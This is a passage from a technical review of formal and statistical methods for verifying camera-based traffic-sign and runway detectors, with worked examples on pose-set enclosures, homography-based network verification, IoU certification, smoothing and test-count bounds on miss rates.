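The toy camera shows how this covers the positions between grid points. With a bar 2.1 pixel widths long and grid positions 0.2 apart, a bar at position 0.45 produces 111000, which no grid position gives. The box from 0.4 to 0.6 contains this position. Across the box, the bar's left end lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and its right end between 2.5 and 2.7, so the convex shape runs from 0.4 to 2.7. It covers the centres of the first three pixels, so the enclosing image is 111000, which covers all three pictures that positions in the box can produce (110000, 111000 and 011000).

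The algorithm needs error bounds only for the sines, cosines and divisions, which all vary smoothly. It does not need a Lipschitz constant for the renderer, because it marks every pixel whose value jumps inside the box as possibly lit.

### Discarding and shrinking the boxes

Algorithm 2 first discards a box if the picture has a lit pixel that the enclosing image does not mark. It also discards a box if any corner area of the picture has no lit pixel. It then shrinks the remaining boxes using the lit pixels in each corner area. Ladner and colleagues call these witness pixels because one of them must contain the true corner.

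Each corner's position is a formula in the six variables that describe the pose, so a limit on where the corner can be is also a limit on the pose. In the following example, which is not from the paper, only two coordinates are unknown: a sideways position x = 0.1α₁ metres and a distance Z = 1 + 0.1α₂ metres. The camera has the usual focal length of 533 pixel widths and faces a sign with one corner 0.2 metres to the right of its centre and another 0.2 metres to the left. Measured from the centre of the picture, the corners' columns are

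right corner: 106.7 + 53.3α₁ − 10.7α₂

left corner: −106.7 + 53.3α₁ + 10.7α₂,

each with an error of at most 7.2 pixels from replacing the division with a straight line. Suppose that the only witness pixels are at columns 130 and −90. The pixel's width adds half a pixel of uncertainty, so each formula must come within 7.7 of its observed value. Adding the two conditions gives α₁ between 0.23 and 0.52. Subtracting them gives α₂ at most 0.41 and no useful lower limit. The sideways range therefore shrinks from 20 centimetres to about 3, but the distance range only from 20 centimetres to 14. A smaller box would have a smaller approximation error and would give a tighter result.

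A filled sign has many lit pixels in each corner area, most of them in the sign's interior. A corner of a convex polygon must lie on its boundary, so the method can rule out some of these pixels where a corner area does not overlap other parts of the target. For pictures without noise, it rules out more using the geometry of the boundary pixels.

The corner test and the method of Santa Cruz and colleagues use different rules for when a pixel is lit. Ladner and colleagues count a pixel as lit if the target overlaps any part of it, so the pixel that contains a corner is always lit. Santa Cruz and colleagues count it as lit only if the target covers its centre. Under that rule, a pixel stays dark if the tip of a corner enters it without reaching the centre, and the corner test could then discard the true pose. A detector that combined the two methods would need a single rule or slightly larger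 corner areas.

The published pixel test also has a gap that the paper does not discuss. The noise budget τ allows noise to light pixels anywhere in the picture, but the test discards a box as soon as one lit pixel lies outside the enclosing image. A single noisy pixel in the sky could make the test discard the true pose. The paper's Theorem 1 guarantees that the true pose survives, but it assumes that the picture comes directly from a pose, without noise. To cover noisy pictures, the test should discard a box only if more than τ lit pixels lie outside its enclosing image. The program used in the experiments presumably includes a similar allowance, because the real pictures had noise everywhere and the true pose always survived.

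This correction weakens the pixel test. With the budget of 3,072 pixels used in the experiments, any picture with at most 3,072 lit pixels passes the test for every box. At one metre, the outline of the slow-vehicle sign is about 657 pixels long, so an event camera that recorded it as a line 3 pixels wide would light only about 2,000 pixels. The corner test would then have to do most of the filtering.

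### Experiments on a runway and a road sign

For the synthetic experiment, Ladner and colleagues simulated an aircraft approaching a runway. The camera had 200 × 200 pixels, and the distance varied from 50 to 350 units (presumably metres). They used three runway markings as targets (the number 30, the letter R and a set of stripes) and sampled 100 random poses. The real-world experiment used the 138 event-camera pictures of the slow-vehicle sign. Its pose region was one metre wide in each direction, at distances from 0.5 to 1.5 metres, with two angles between −5 and 5 degrees and the third between −15 and 15.

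The table gives averages for each target. The size of the pose set is its share of the pose region's volume.

| Target | Boxes | Boxes left after filtering | Pose set after filtering | Final pose set | Time per picture (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 30 | 5,979 | 41.6 | 1.29% | 0.16% | 2.81 |
| Letter R | 3,966 | 28.5 | 4.28% | 0.30% | 2.10 |
| Stripes | 1,405 | 30.8 | 4.82% | 0.64% | 2.10 |
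| Sign, raw pictures | 666 | 88.7 | not given | 5.54% | 3.39 |
| Sign, after denoising | 666 | 48.6 | not given | 1.17% | 2.14 |

The final set contained the true pose in every case. For the real pictures, this is weaker evidence than it appears, because Ladner and colleagues chose the noise budget from measurements in the same setting.

The percentages make the results look more precise than they are, because a six-dimensional set can have a small volume and still be wide in every coordinate. A box that covers 48 percent of the range in each coordinate has only about 1.2 percent of the total volume. After denoising, the average pose set for the sign therefore has the same volume as a box 48 centimetres wide in each direction, with angles uncertain by about 5, 5 and 14 degrees. The actual sets have other shapes and may be much narrower in some coordinates. In the runway experiment, the estimates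 were tighter near the target, since distant views look more alike.

The boxes are large for the same reason. Dividing each of the six coordinates of the sign's region into three intervals would give 729 boxes, more than the 666 in the experiment. An average box therefore spans about a third of the region in each coordinate, which is 34 centimetres for the position coordinates. Its enclosing image covers far more of the picture than any single view of the sign. Storing one enclosing image per box takes only about 26 megabytes.

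An automatic procedure sets the box sizes, starting with the whole region. If the error terms in a box's corner areas are too large relative to the straight-line terms, the program splits the box in half along the coordinates that matter most and repeats the check on each piece. In a separate test of the enclosing images, the error terms averaged 18.6 percent of the straight-line terms. Preparing all the boxes took between 10 minutes and 1.9 hours for the runway targets.

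Ladner and colleagues' measurements show that shrinking the boxes greatly increases the computation time, although they write that it barely does. Filtering alone took 0.05 to 0.23 seconds on a laptop processor, and the complete method took 12 to 42 times as long. The main experiments took between 2.1 and 3.4 seconds per picture, although they summarise the time as just over a second. They expect a faster programming language and a graphics card to reduce these times.

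In an ablation study on image size, going from 100 × 100 to 500 × 500 pixels raised the number of boxes from 286 to 2,592, but only 25 to 30 boxes remained after filtering at every size. The time about tripled, from 1.47 to 4.50 seconds, a modest increase for 25 times as many pixels. No experiment varied the noise budget, so the two rows for raw and denoised pictures are the only evidence about how noise affects the size of the pose set.

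### What the boxes prove about presence

Proposition 2 of Ladner and colleagues implies a theorem about detection, though they do not state it. Suppose the camera sees the target from a pose in the region. The boxes cover the region, so one of them contains the pose, and that box's enclosing image marks every pixel of the ideal image. Noise can light at most τ other pixels, so at most τ lit pixels lie outside the enclosing image, and the corrected pixel test keeps the box. Therefore, if the test discards every box, the target is not in view from any pose in the region.

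A detector that reports "absent" only in this case never misses the target, as long as the noise stays within the budget. If it also uses the corner test or the shrinking step, the guarantee also requires that noise never switches off pixels along the target's edges. The filter alone is enough for this use. It took at most 0.23 seconds on average on the synthetic pictures, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 3 metres in that time.

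A surviving box does not prove that the target is present. A completely dark picture passes the pixel test for every box, because it has no lit pixels that could lie outside an enclosing image. The corner test rejects the dark picture, but it accepts a picture with nine lit dots where the corners of a slow-vehicle sign would be. The shrinking step cannot remove these dots, because a real sign would have its corners in those places, and using smaller boxes does not help either.

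The tests can also fail to rule out ordinary road signs. Suppose a round sign 0.75 metres wide stands 10 metres ahead, and one box includes head-on views of a stop sign of the same width at 10 and 10.83 metres. At 10 metres, the octagon covers the whole round sign, so the picture passes the pixel test. At 10.83 metres, the octagon looks slightly smaller and all eight corners lie within the round sign's outline, so the picture passes the corner test and the shrinking step doesn't eliminate the box either. Using a box with a smaller range of distances could rule out the round sign if the noise budget were small enough.

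The experiments did not test for such false detections, because every picture contained the target. Counting the surviving boxes on pictures of empty roads and other signs would show how often the detector could return "absent".

The method could be extended by storing a second image for each box, marking the pixels that are lit at every pose in the box. Ladner and colleagues do not include this step. A picture in which more than τ of these pixels are dark cannot come from the box. With the toy camera and a bar 2 pixel widths long, the second pixel is lit at every position from 0 to 1, while the first and third may be on or off. The two stored images therefore allow four pictures: 010000, 110000, 011000 and 111000. The camera can actually produce the second and third, and the dark picture is now excluded. The extension would be less useful for event cameras, which often leave the inside of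 a sign dark.

### Interval images of three-dimensional scenes

In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues use this pair of bounds for colour images of whole scenes. Their interval image gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value for red, green and blue. The scene is a computer model made of coloured triangles. The camera can be anywhere in a small region of space but always points in the same direction.

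The main difficulty in such a scene is that near objects hide distant ones. For each triangle, the method computes which pixels the triangle can cover and a range of distances at each pixel. At each pixel, it then drops any triangle that always lies behind another. In one example, a red triangle covers a pixel from every camera position, at a distance between 10 and 10.5, and a green one is never closer than 20, so the pixel is certainly red. At a neighbouring pixel, the red triangle is visible from only some of the positions, so the colour interval has to include red, green and the white background.

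An interval image treats pixels and colour channels independently, so it also includes combinations of values that the camera could never record, but it takes much less computation than an exact list of images. For a scene of buildings with 5,187 edges, Habeeb and colleagues computed the interval image of the starting region in 3 minutes. An earlier program, which divided space into regions with identical images, took more than nine hours to find 22 of those regions.

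Habeeb and colleagues use interval images to check whether a drone or warehouse robot steered by a trained network can hit anything. To do so, they find all the directions the network could choose for the images in each region. Their camera had only 49 × 49 pixels, but the largest scenes still took more than three days. Some runs with a more distant destination did not finish within 20 hours.

Unlike the method of Ladner and colleagues, this approach can account for known clutter. But it requires a complete model of the surroundings, and a sign detector has to work at junctions that nobody has modelled.

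*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) allows the camera to rotate as well as move. It represents a scene as Gaussian splats, soft coloured blobs that a program fits to photographs. Splats can represent solid objects such as traffic cones, as well as flat signs. Each blob's appearance depends smoothly on the pose, so the method can bound it with straight lines, much as Ladner and colleagues bound the sine.

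The order of the blobs is harder to bound because it can change suddenly as the camera moves. If a program bounds each place in the order separately, it may count the same blob several times. Li and colleagues instead determine, for each pair of blobs, which can hide the other. In an example with three blobs, this reduced the upper bound for red at one pixel from 0.653 to 0.575, and the largest value found by sampling was 0.574.

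The bounds are much looser for realistic scenes. Li and colleagues measure the gap between the lowest and highest colour of each pixel, which can be at most 1.73, the distance from black to white. For a model of a toy bulldozer at 80 × 80 pixels, with the camera free to move by 0.1 units along each axis, the average gap was 0.85, compared with 0.31 from random sampling. The computation took 45 minutes. In 10 of their 13 main tests, the largest gap in the picture was 1.73, so the method proved nothing about the colour of at least one pixel.

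Splitting the range of poses into more parts tightens the bounds slowly. For a scene with pine trees, going from 100 to 200 parts reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.41 but raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes. On scenes from Habeeb and colleagues, the new program was up to 14 times faster, but its average gap was larger for larger camera movements.

In a later paper with the same main title, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) extend the method to neural radiance fields, in which a trained network gives the colour and opacity at each point in space. They also pass the resulting sets of images to networks trained for classification, object detection and pose estimation.

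These guarantees for learned scenes apply to the scene model, not to the real place. A splat model can match its photographs exactly and still be wrong from an angle that no photograph covered, and the computed bounds do not include this error. For a flat sign with known dimensions, the geometric calculation of Ladner and colleagues avoids this problem and takes far less time per box.

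## Verifying a detector that has already been trained

The methods described so far build a detector around the known geometry of a sign, but most sign detectors are ordinary neural networks trained on photographs. Verifying such a network requires finding a set that contains every image it could receive, then proving that its output is correct for the whole set.

### From one view of a sign to another

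In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) start with one photograph of a flat object and use a homography to calculate how the object would look after a small camera movement. A homography maps one view of a plane to another and keeps straight lines straight.

Let X be a point on the sign, measured in the camera's frame before the movement. Every such point satisfies n · X + d = 0, where n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the sign and the size of d is the camera's distance from the sign's plane. The movement changes X to X′ = RX + t, with a rotation R and a shift t. Since −(n · X)/d equals 1 everywhere on the sign, multiplying t by it changes nothing:

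X′ = RX − t(n · X)/d = (R − t nᵀ/d) X.

With the intrinsic matrix K, this gives the homography

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹,

which takes a pixel position in the old picture directly to its position in the new one. If a sign faces the camera from 10 metres away and the camera moves 10 centimetres sideways, the whole sign shifts by 533 × 0.1 / 10, or about 5.3 pixels.

When the camera only rotates, t is zero and the distance disappears from the formula, so the result is exact for the entire scene, including the background. If the camera from the earlier sections turns one degree to the side, the picture shifts by 9.3 pixels at the centre and by 10.7 pixels at a point 200 columns away. When the camera changes position, however, near and distant objects shift by different amounts. Durand and colleagues ignore this effect and treat the whole picture as one plane.

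Their formulas for changes of position assume that this plane is the ground. For a camera 1.5 metres above a road, a sideways movement of 10 centimetres shifts the picture by 5.3 pixels at 80 rows below the horizon, by 16 pixels at 240 rows below, and not at all at the horizon. This slants the picture, whereas an upright sign facing the camera would shift without slanting. The general formula for H can represent an upright sign, but the published tests use the ground plane. (The paper's matrix for the sideways movement is correct, but the formula printed below it divides one term by the focal length instead of the camera's height.)

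### Bounding the value of each pixel

To draw the new picture, a program applies the inverse of H to the position of each new pixel to find the matching point in the photograph. This point usually lies between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest ones, a method called bilinear interpolation.

The averaging removes the obstacle that made the Lipschitz argument of Santa Cruz and colleagues fail. An interpolated pixel changes gradually instead of jumping between 0 and 1, so its value has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the camera movement. However, the proof applies only to resampled photographs. A real camera that moves closer to a sign records new detail, which interpolation cannot supply. The program also has to fill in pixels that come into view at the picture's edge, and the main tests make them black.

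The value of one pixel can follow a complicated curve as the camera moves. Durand and colleagues enclose this curve between straight lines, using a method that Batten and colleagues developed for flat rotations and similar changes:

1. Divide the range of the movement into parts, usually two.
2. Calculate the pixel's value at several points in each part, and fit one line just above these values and another just below.
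3. Find the largest amount by which the curve could cross each line between the sampled points.
4. Shift each line by that amount, so that it bounds the whole curve.

For example, suppose a movement κ ranges from 0 to 2, and a pixel's value rises linearly from 0.2 at κ = 0 to 0.9 at κ = 1, then falls linearly to 0.5 at κ = 2. A program that samples κ = 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2 fits the upper line 0.475 + 0.15κ. This line lies on or above all four samples, but at κ = 1 it is only 0.625, below the pixel's actual value of 0.9.

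The third step finds the missing peak. The curve changes by at most 0.7 per unit of κ and the line by 0.15, so the gap between them changes by at most 0.85 per unit. The curve touches the line at κ = 0.5 and κ = 1.5. Every point between these two is within 0.5 of one of them, so the curve can rise above the line there by at most 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. The program then splits the interval in half and finds an excess of 0.275 at κ = 1. Further splitting shows that the excess never exceeds 0.285, which is within the tests' tolerance of 0.01 of the value found at κ = 1. Raising the line by 0.285 gives 0.76 + 0.15κ, which is valid everywhere.

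A single line is a loose bound here because it allows 0.76 at κ = 0, where the true value is 0.2. Two lines, 0.2 + 0.7κ and 1.3 − 0.4κ, meet at κ = 1 and follow the curve exactly. In a comparison on flat rotations, using two lines along with other changes made the bounds up to 7 percent tighter than the earlier program's and cut computation time by about 90 percent for small rotations.

The third step is valid only if the Lipschitz constant is large enough. According to an erratum from April 2026, the code left out the slope of the fitted line (0.15 in the example). Without the slope, the constant is too small, so the program may stop searching before it finds the highest peak. Durand and colleagues corrected the code but do not say whether the published rates changed.

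### Carrying the bounds through the network

The lines for all the pixels go to VENUS, a program that tries to prove statements about ReLU networks. Every line depends on the same movement κ, so VENUS can account for how the pixels change together.

Suppose κ lies between 0 and 1, and a network outputs "stop sign" when pixel A is brighter than pixel B. The bounds put A within 0.02 of 0.4 + 0.4κ and B within 0.02 of 0.3 + 0.4κ. The separate ranges, 0.38 to 0.82 for A and 0.28 to 0.72 for B, overlap, so they can't show that A is always brighter. When VENUS subtracts B's formula from A's, κ cancels and the difference lies between 0.06 and 0.14, so the output is "stop sign" for every κ in the range. Durand and colleagues had to extend VENUS to do this, because it previously accepted only a fixed range for each pixel.

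A real network has many layers, and its ReLUs complicate the calculation. If a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, VENUS splits the problem into two cases and calculates new bounds for each. It repeats this up to a set limit, then passes the unresolved cases to a general optimisation program. With enough time, the procedure always ends in a proof or a counterexample, but the number of cases can double with every such ReLU.

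The lines enclose the possible pixel values without matching them exactly, so VENUS may find a counterexample with a combination of values that no camera movement produces. Such a counterexample does not show that the network fails. The share of verified images is therefore a lower limit on the share for which the network's output stays correct.

### Verified rates for camera movements

Durand and colleagues tested networks from VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. They used 100 images from each of three collections and changed one part of the pose at a time. The table gives the percentage of images for which the network's output was correct and VENUS proved that this output stayed the same throughout the range.

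| Camera movement | Range | Handwritten digits | Everyday objects | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about the line of sight | 0 to 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Turn up or down | 0 to 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Turn left or right | 0 to 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward | 0 to 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |

The rates are highest for rotation about the line of sight and for sideways movement. In this model, these movements only rotate or slant the picture, without any perspective effect. Training often includes similar changes. Larger networks generally did worse. For turns to the left or right, the rate on digits fell from 25 percent for the smallest network to 7 percent for the largest.

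The size of the movement matters just as much. On the digits, VENUS verified 76 percent of the images for turns of up to 1 degree, 57 percent for 3 degrees, 25 percent for 5 degrees and none for 10 degrees. These angles do not apply directly to a real camera, because the image collections do not specify a focal length, so Durand and colleagues chose one that produced reasonable changes.

For the traffic signs, VENUS verified none of the 600 combinations of image and movement and ran out of time on 178. Verification took about 89 minutes on average, compared with 8 seconds for a digit. The network classifies images of 30 × 30 pixels, and its file name suggests that it has quantised layers, which round values to a few levels. Filling the edges with reflected image content instead of black made no difference. Durand and colleagues add that these traffic-sign networks also lack robustness to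 simple changes in pixel values, citing the reports on the 2023 and 2025 competitions. The zero rate therefore reflects the weakness of these networks more than the difficulty of camera movements.

They also trained a classifier to report whether a runway is visible in a 32 × 32 pixel image. Of the images tested, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, VENUS verified 16 percent for movements of 10 centimetres and 1 percent for rotations of 1 degree. On the full test set, the classifier missed 26 of 187 runways (14 percent) without camera movement.

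Other work on runways shows how network size affects such proofs. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante et al.) examines a Boeing network with about 2 million parameters that locates 16 points on a runway. For 20 images, it used VENUS to check whether all 16 points stayed in the same place when every pixel changed independently by a small amount. VENUS proved this for all 20 images with changes of up to 0.00000001, but for none with changes of up to 0.001, where it found counterexamples for 8 and ran out of time on the other 12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step of an 8-bit camera is about 0.004, so even a change of 0.001 is smaller than the smallest change such a camera can record.

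### Proofs that start from one image

A homography proof covers only views close to the photograph it starts from, and it assumes that the lighting, background and any dirt on the sign stay the same. It therefore establishes local robustness to camera movements rather than to arbitrary pixel changes.

An engineer could try to cover a pose region with proofs from many starting images. If each proof covered 10 centimetres in every direction and 1 degree in every angle at once, the box around the slow-vehicle sign's pose region would need about 100 million proofs. At 50 seconds each, the average total time for a digit, they would take about 160 years on one laptop. This estimate is optimistic because the published tests change only one coordinate at a time, and the derivation of the Lipschitz constant covers only that case.

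Yang and Rinard had already verified a network over a whole region of camera positions and angles in 2019, for a much simpler problem. Their algorithm, Tiler, divides the region into small tiles, rather than starting from photographs, and calculates the range of values each pixel can take within each tile. A verifier then finds the range of outputs the network can give for those pixel values. The tile also fixes the range of correct answers, and comparing the two ranges gives the largest possible error in that tile.

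For example, suppose a tile contains camera offsets between 10.0 and 10.1, and the network's output for that tile lies between 9.2 and 10.8. The error is then at most 0.9, which would occur if the true offset were 10.1 and the output 9.2. The largest of these per-tile bounds is a bound on the error for the whole region.

In the road scene, the network estimates the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from greyscale images of 32 × 32 pixels. The offset ranges from −40 to 40 units and the angle from −60 to 60 degrees. The road extends 50 units to each side.

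| | Proved limit on the error | Largest error found by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 12.66 units | 9.12 units |
| Angle | 7.13° | 4.08° |

The limits are fairly tight, since the true maximum lies between the two columns. For 99 percent of the region, the proved limit on the offset error is below 2.65 units, so a few difficult views determine the overall figure.

Verifying the 960,000 tiles involved solving 3.84 million optimisation problems and took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over 2 seconds of processor time per tile. At the same speed, these processors would need more than 150 million years to cover the box around the slow-vehicle sign's pose region with tiles of 1 millimetre and 0.1 degrees. Larger tiles would be faster, but the pixel ranges would soon become too wide to prove anything. Tiler can limit the computation by starting with large tiles and dividing only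 those it fails to verify.

Tiling could also supply a certified radius for the encoder of Santa Cruz and colleagues, because Tiler needs no Lipschitz constant for the renderer. Yang and Rinard already use their error limit in a similar way. For each new picture, they search only the tiles close to the network's estimate and flag the picture if it fits none of them. For six unknowns, an engineer could enclose the pictures from each tile with the method of Ladner and colleagues and then use a verifier to bound the encoder's output. Nobody has shown that the resulting radius would be small enough to help.

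Yang and Rinard also studied a network that classifies a sign as square, triangular or round from laser distance measurements. Because the measurements contain random noise with no fixed maximum, they widened each range by five standard deviations, which covers all 1,024 measurements with a probability above 99.9 percent. Every scene in this study contains a sign, so even a perfect result would not rule out false detections in scenes without one.

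### Networks that output boxes

The networks above assign a label to a picture or estimate a few numbers. A practical detector also has to locate the sign, usually by drawing a rectangular box around it. Engineers compare this box with the correct one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU, and a common rule counts a detection as correct if its IoU exceeds 0.5.

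Suppose the correct box is 40 × 40 pixels and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 1,200 of the 2,000 pixels they cover together, so the IoU is 0.6. The detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but as a miss at 0.7. For boxes of equal size, a threshold of 0.5 allows a sideways error of up to a third of the width, which is 13 pixels for this sign but about 4 pixels for a stop sign 30 metres away.

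Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, turn this rule into a property that a verifier can check. Verifiers often cannot handle division, so they replace the condition IoU > τ with the equivalent condition

shared area − τ · combined area > 0.

They add layers to the network that calculate the left-hand side, and then use the verifier Alpha-Beta-CROWN to try to prove that it stays positive. For the shifted box, the left-hand side is 1,200 − 0.5 × 2,000 = 200 at a threshold of 0.5 and 1,200 − 0.7 × 2,000 = −200 at 0.7. The shared area is its width times its height, and both depend on the network's output, so the verifier has to handle a product of two unknown numbers. Not every verifier for ReLU networks can do this. It also contradicts their statement that the new layers only subtract and multiply by known numbers.

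The traffic-sign detector has about 2 million parameters and takes images of 64 × 64 pixels. Each pixel may change independently by up to a fixed amount. With changes of up to 0.0001 and an IoU threshold of 0.5, the verifier proved for all 100 test images that the sign would not be missed. The number fell to 84 at a threshold of 0.6 and to 55 at 0.7. With changes of up to 0.01, the verifier found counterexamples for 4, 28 and 58 images at the same three thresholds. Much of the drop in proofs at higher thresholds probably comes from the detector's ordinary inaccuracy. Its average IoU was only 0.732 without any changes, so many boxes must have started close to the threshold of 0.7 or below it.

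Elboher and colleagues also compared their method with an earlier one by Cohen and colleagues, which calculates a range for the IoU directly. The table shows the best version of the earlier method. The runway detector has about 17 million parameters and takes images of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Test | Method | Proved correct | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Elboher and colleagues | 183 | 240 | 257 |
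| Digits | Earlier method | 240 | 0 | 440 |
| Runways | Elboher and colleagues | 135 | 259 | 286 |
| Runways | Earlier method | 263 | 0 | 457 |

Elboher and colleagues emphasise that their method decides about 70 percent more cases than the earlier method. All of that gain comes from counterexamples. The earlier method proved more cases correct in both tests, although the runway comparison is inexact because the totals differ. For a certificate, the number of proofs matters more. Counterexamples help an engineer find and correct weaknesses, and here each one is an actual picture within the permitted changes.

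These detectors always draw exactly one box, and every test image contains exactly one object. Elboher and colleagues point out that a false detection is then the same as a miss, because a box in the wrong place is both. A sign detector on a road also has to draw no box when there is no sign, and these proofs do not address that case.

### Smoothing

Smoothing avoids the calculation through the network's layers, so it can handle much larger networks. A program makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the median of the outputs. This median changes only slowly as the picture changes, whatever the network's internal structure.

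The effect on a detector's confidence has an exact limit. Suppose the noise in each pixel follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a camera movement changes the picture by a distance M. Then the new median is at least as high as the old percentile

q = Φ(−M/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x. If M equals σ, q is about 0.159. When at least 84.1 percent of the noisy copies of the original picture have a confidence above 0.8, the median for the changed picture is therefore also above 0.8.

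To cover a range of movements, an engineer calculates pictures at poses spaced closely enough that every possible picture is within M of a calculated one. The lowest percentile among the calculated pictures then bounds the confidence for the whole range.

The certificate holds only with a stated probability because a program has to estimate the percentile from a limited number of noisy copies. With 1,000 copies, about 159 outputs should lie below the true 15.9th percentile, but an unlucky sample may contain far fewer. Using the 120th-lowest output as the limit allows for this, and the limit is then valid with a probability above 99.9 percent. The remaining probability, less than 0.1 percent, is the chance that the certificate is wrong, not the share of camera poses at which the detector fails. The smoothed detector in the car also has to estimate its median from a limited sample, which adds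 a small chance of error for every picture.

Smoothing needs very closely spaced poses. If a square sign of 100 × 100 pixels has grey values that change gradually at its edges, a sideways shift of s pixels changes about 200 edge pixels by s each, which is a distance of 14.1 · s. With σ = 0.25, keeping M at or below σ requires shifts of at most 0.018 pixels. At one metre, the calculated poses must then be at most 0.066 millimetres apart, so a range of 10 centimetres needs about 1,500 poses and 1.5 million runs of the network. That is feasible for one pose coordinate but not for all six.

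The small chances of error also add up over 1,500 poses. For the whole certificate to hold with 99.9 percent probability, each estimate must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, so the program must use roughly the 100th-lowest output instead of the 120th.

*COMMIT* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner. The movements it covers are rotations and shifts of the car ahead, not of the camera, but the calculation has the same form. In 62 simulated scenes with a rotating car, the best detector had a certified confidence of at least 0.8 in every scene and a certified IoU of at least 0.5 in 53 percent of them. The certificates assume that within each small step of the movement, the picture changes most at the ends of the step. Huang and colleagues checked this assumption only by experiment.

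Durand and colleagues report that existing smoothing methods for camera movements require a point cloud, a three-dimensional model of the scene made of measured points. Hu, Liu and Zhao (2023), in *Robustness Verification for Perception Models against Camera Motion Perturbations*, consider probabilistic certificates insufficient for safety-critical uses because some may be false. They use a dense point cloud to bound every pixel with straight lines, then pass the bounds to an ordinary verifier, which gives a certificate without sampling. They found this more efficient than smoothing for small movements.

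### Sampling a complete detector

Smoothing certifies a modified detector that runs the network many times for each picture. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, leave the detector unchanged. YOLO is a widely used family of detectors that first propose many boxes, each with a class and a confidence. A filter called non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping the box with the higher confidence when two boxes of the same class overlap strongly.

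This filter can delete a correct box that the network has proposed. Suppose one box fits a stop sign well and has a confidence of 0.80, while a badly placed box overlaps it with a confidence of 0.79. A little noise can reverse their ranking, and the filter then deletes the good box. A proof about the network's proposals alone would not rule out this error.

Liu and colleagues define object disappearance as the case in which no remaining box has both the correct class and a sufficient IoU. They estimate that even a basic calculation of bounds for a YOLO network with 640 × 640 colour pixels could require more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory, so they estimate the range of outputs by sampling:

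1. Run the network on randomly changed copies of one picture and record how far each output moves.
2. Run it on a new set of copies, and enlarge all the recorded ranges by a common factor until they contain every new output as well.
3. Look for a box that has the correct class, a sufficient confidence and a sufficient IoU throughout these ranges, and that no badly placed box can remove.
4. If there is no such box, find outputs within the ranges that would make the object disappear. If the network is unlikely to produce them, exclude them and repeat the third step.

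The second step provides the guarantee. It fits only one number, the common factor, so the required sample size does not depend on how many outputs the network has. With 2,444 samples, the formula gives 99.9 percent confidence that at least 99 percent of all randomly changed copies produce outputs within the ranges. The third step is an exact calculation that covers all outputs in the ranges and every possible effect of the filter.

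The guarantee allows up to 1 percent of the copies to fall outside the ranges, and it depends on how the program draws the copies. Liu and colleagues change the pixels at random within a small limit. Random changes to 1.2 million pixel values almost never form an organised pattern, such as the shifted edge that a camera movement produces, so a favourable result is little evidence about other camera poses. In principle, a program could instead draw random poses and render a picture from each one. The guarantee would then apply to the share of poses covered, but not to any particular pose.

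## What statistical testing can show about a sign detector

Statistical testing needs no access to a detector's design, so it also works for a production car whose software is secret. An engineer runs the detector on pictures with known answers, counts the mistakes and calculates an upper limit on how often it will fail in similar use. The strength of the result depends on the number of tests and how the engineer chose them.

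### Faultless tests and the miss rate

Suppose the detector misses a sign with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, so the result of one does not change the odds in the next. The detector then completes n tests without a miss with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n tests without a miss, the engineer can state with 95 percent confidence that the detector's miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because a detector with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all n tests. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 tests the limit is close to 3/n.

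| Independent tests, all without a miss | Limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,320 | 0.23% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1 sign in 10,000 takes about 29,960 tests without a miss. For 99 percent confidence, it takes about 46,050.

A 95 percent confidence level means that if engineers tested many detectors that were all worse than the limit, at most 5 percent of them would pass. The confidence level is not the probability that a particular detector is good enough, which would also depend on how good such detectors usually are.

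A detector's true miss rate has to be much lower than the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. With a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, it would complete 29,956 tests without a miss only 22 percent of the time. For a 90 percent chance, its miss rate would have to be about 1 in 300,000.

An engineer can also allow some misses by running more tests. If the detector misses one sign, showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,400 tests, and with two misses it takes about 63,000. The engineer has to fix the number of tests and the permitted misses in advance, because starting again after every failure gives a bad detector more chances to pass. A detector with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5 percent chance of passing each attempt and a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Correcting the detector and retesting it on the same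 pictures also proves little, since the correction may work only for those pictures.

The same formula applies to false detections, but the engineer needs a separate set of pictures without signs. The limit also has to be much stricter if it is set per frame. A camera that records 25 frames per second produces 90,000 frames an hour, so a false-detection rate of 1 in 10,000 frames would produce an average of nine frames with false detections every hour.

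### Why video frames are not independent tests

If the 1,320 tests in the table were consecutive frames of one video, passing all of them would not show that the miss rate is at most 0.23 percent, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

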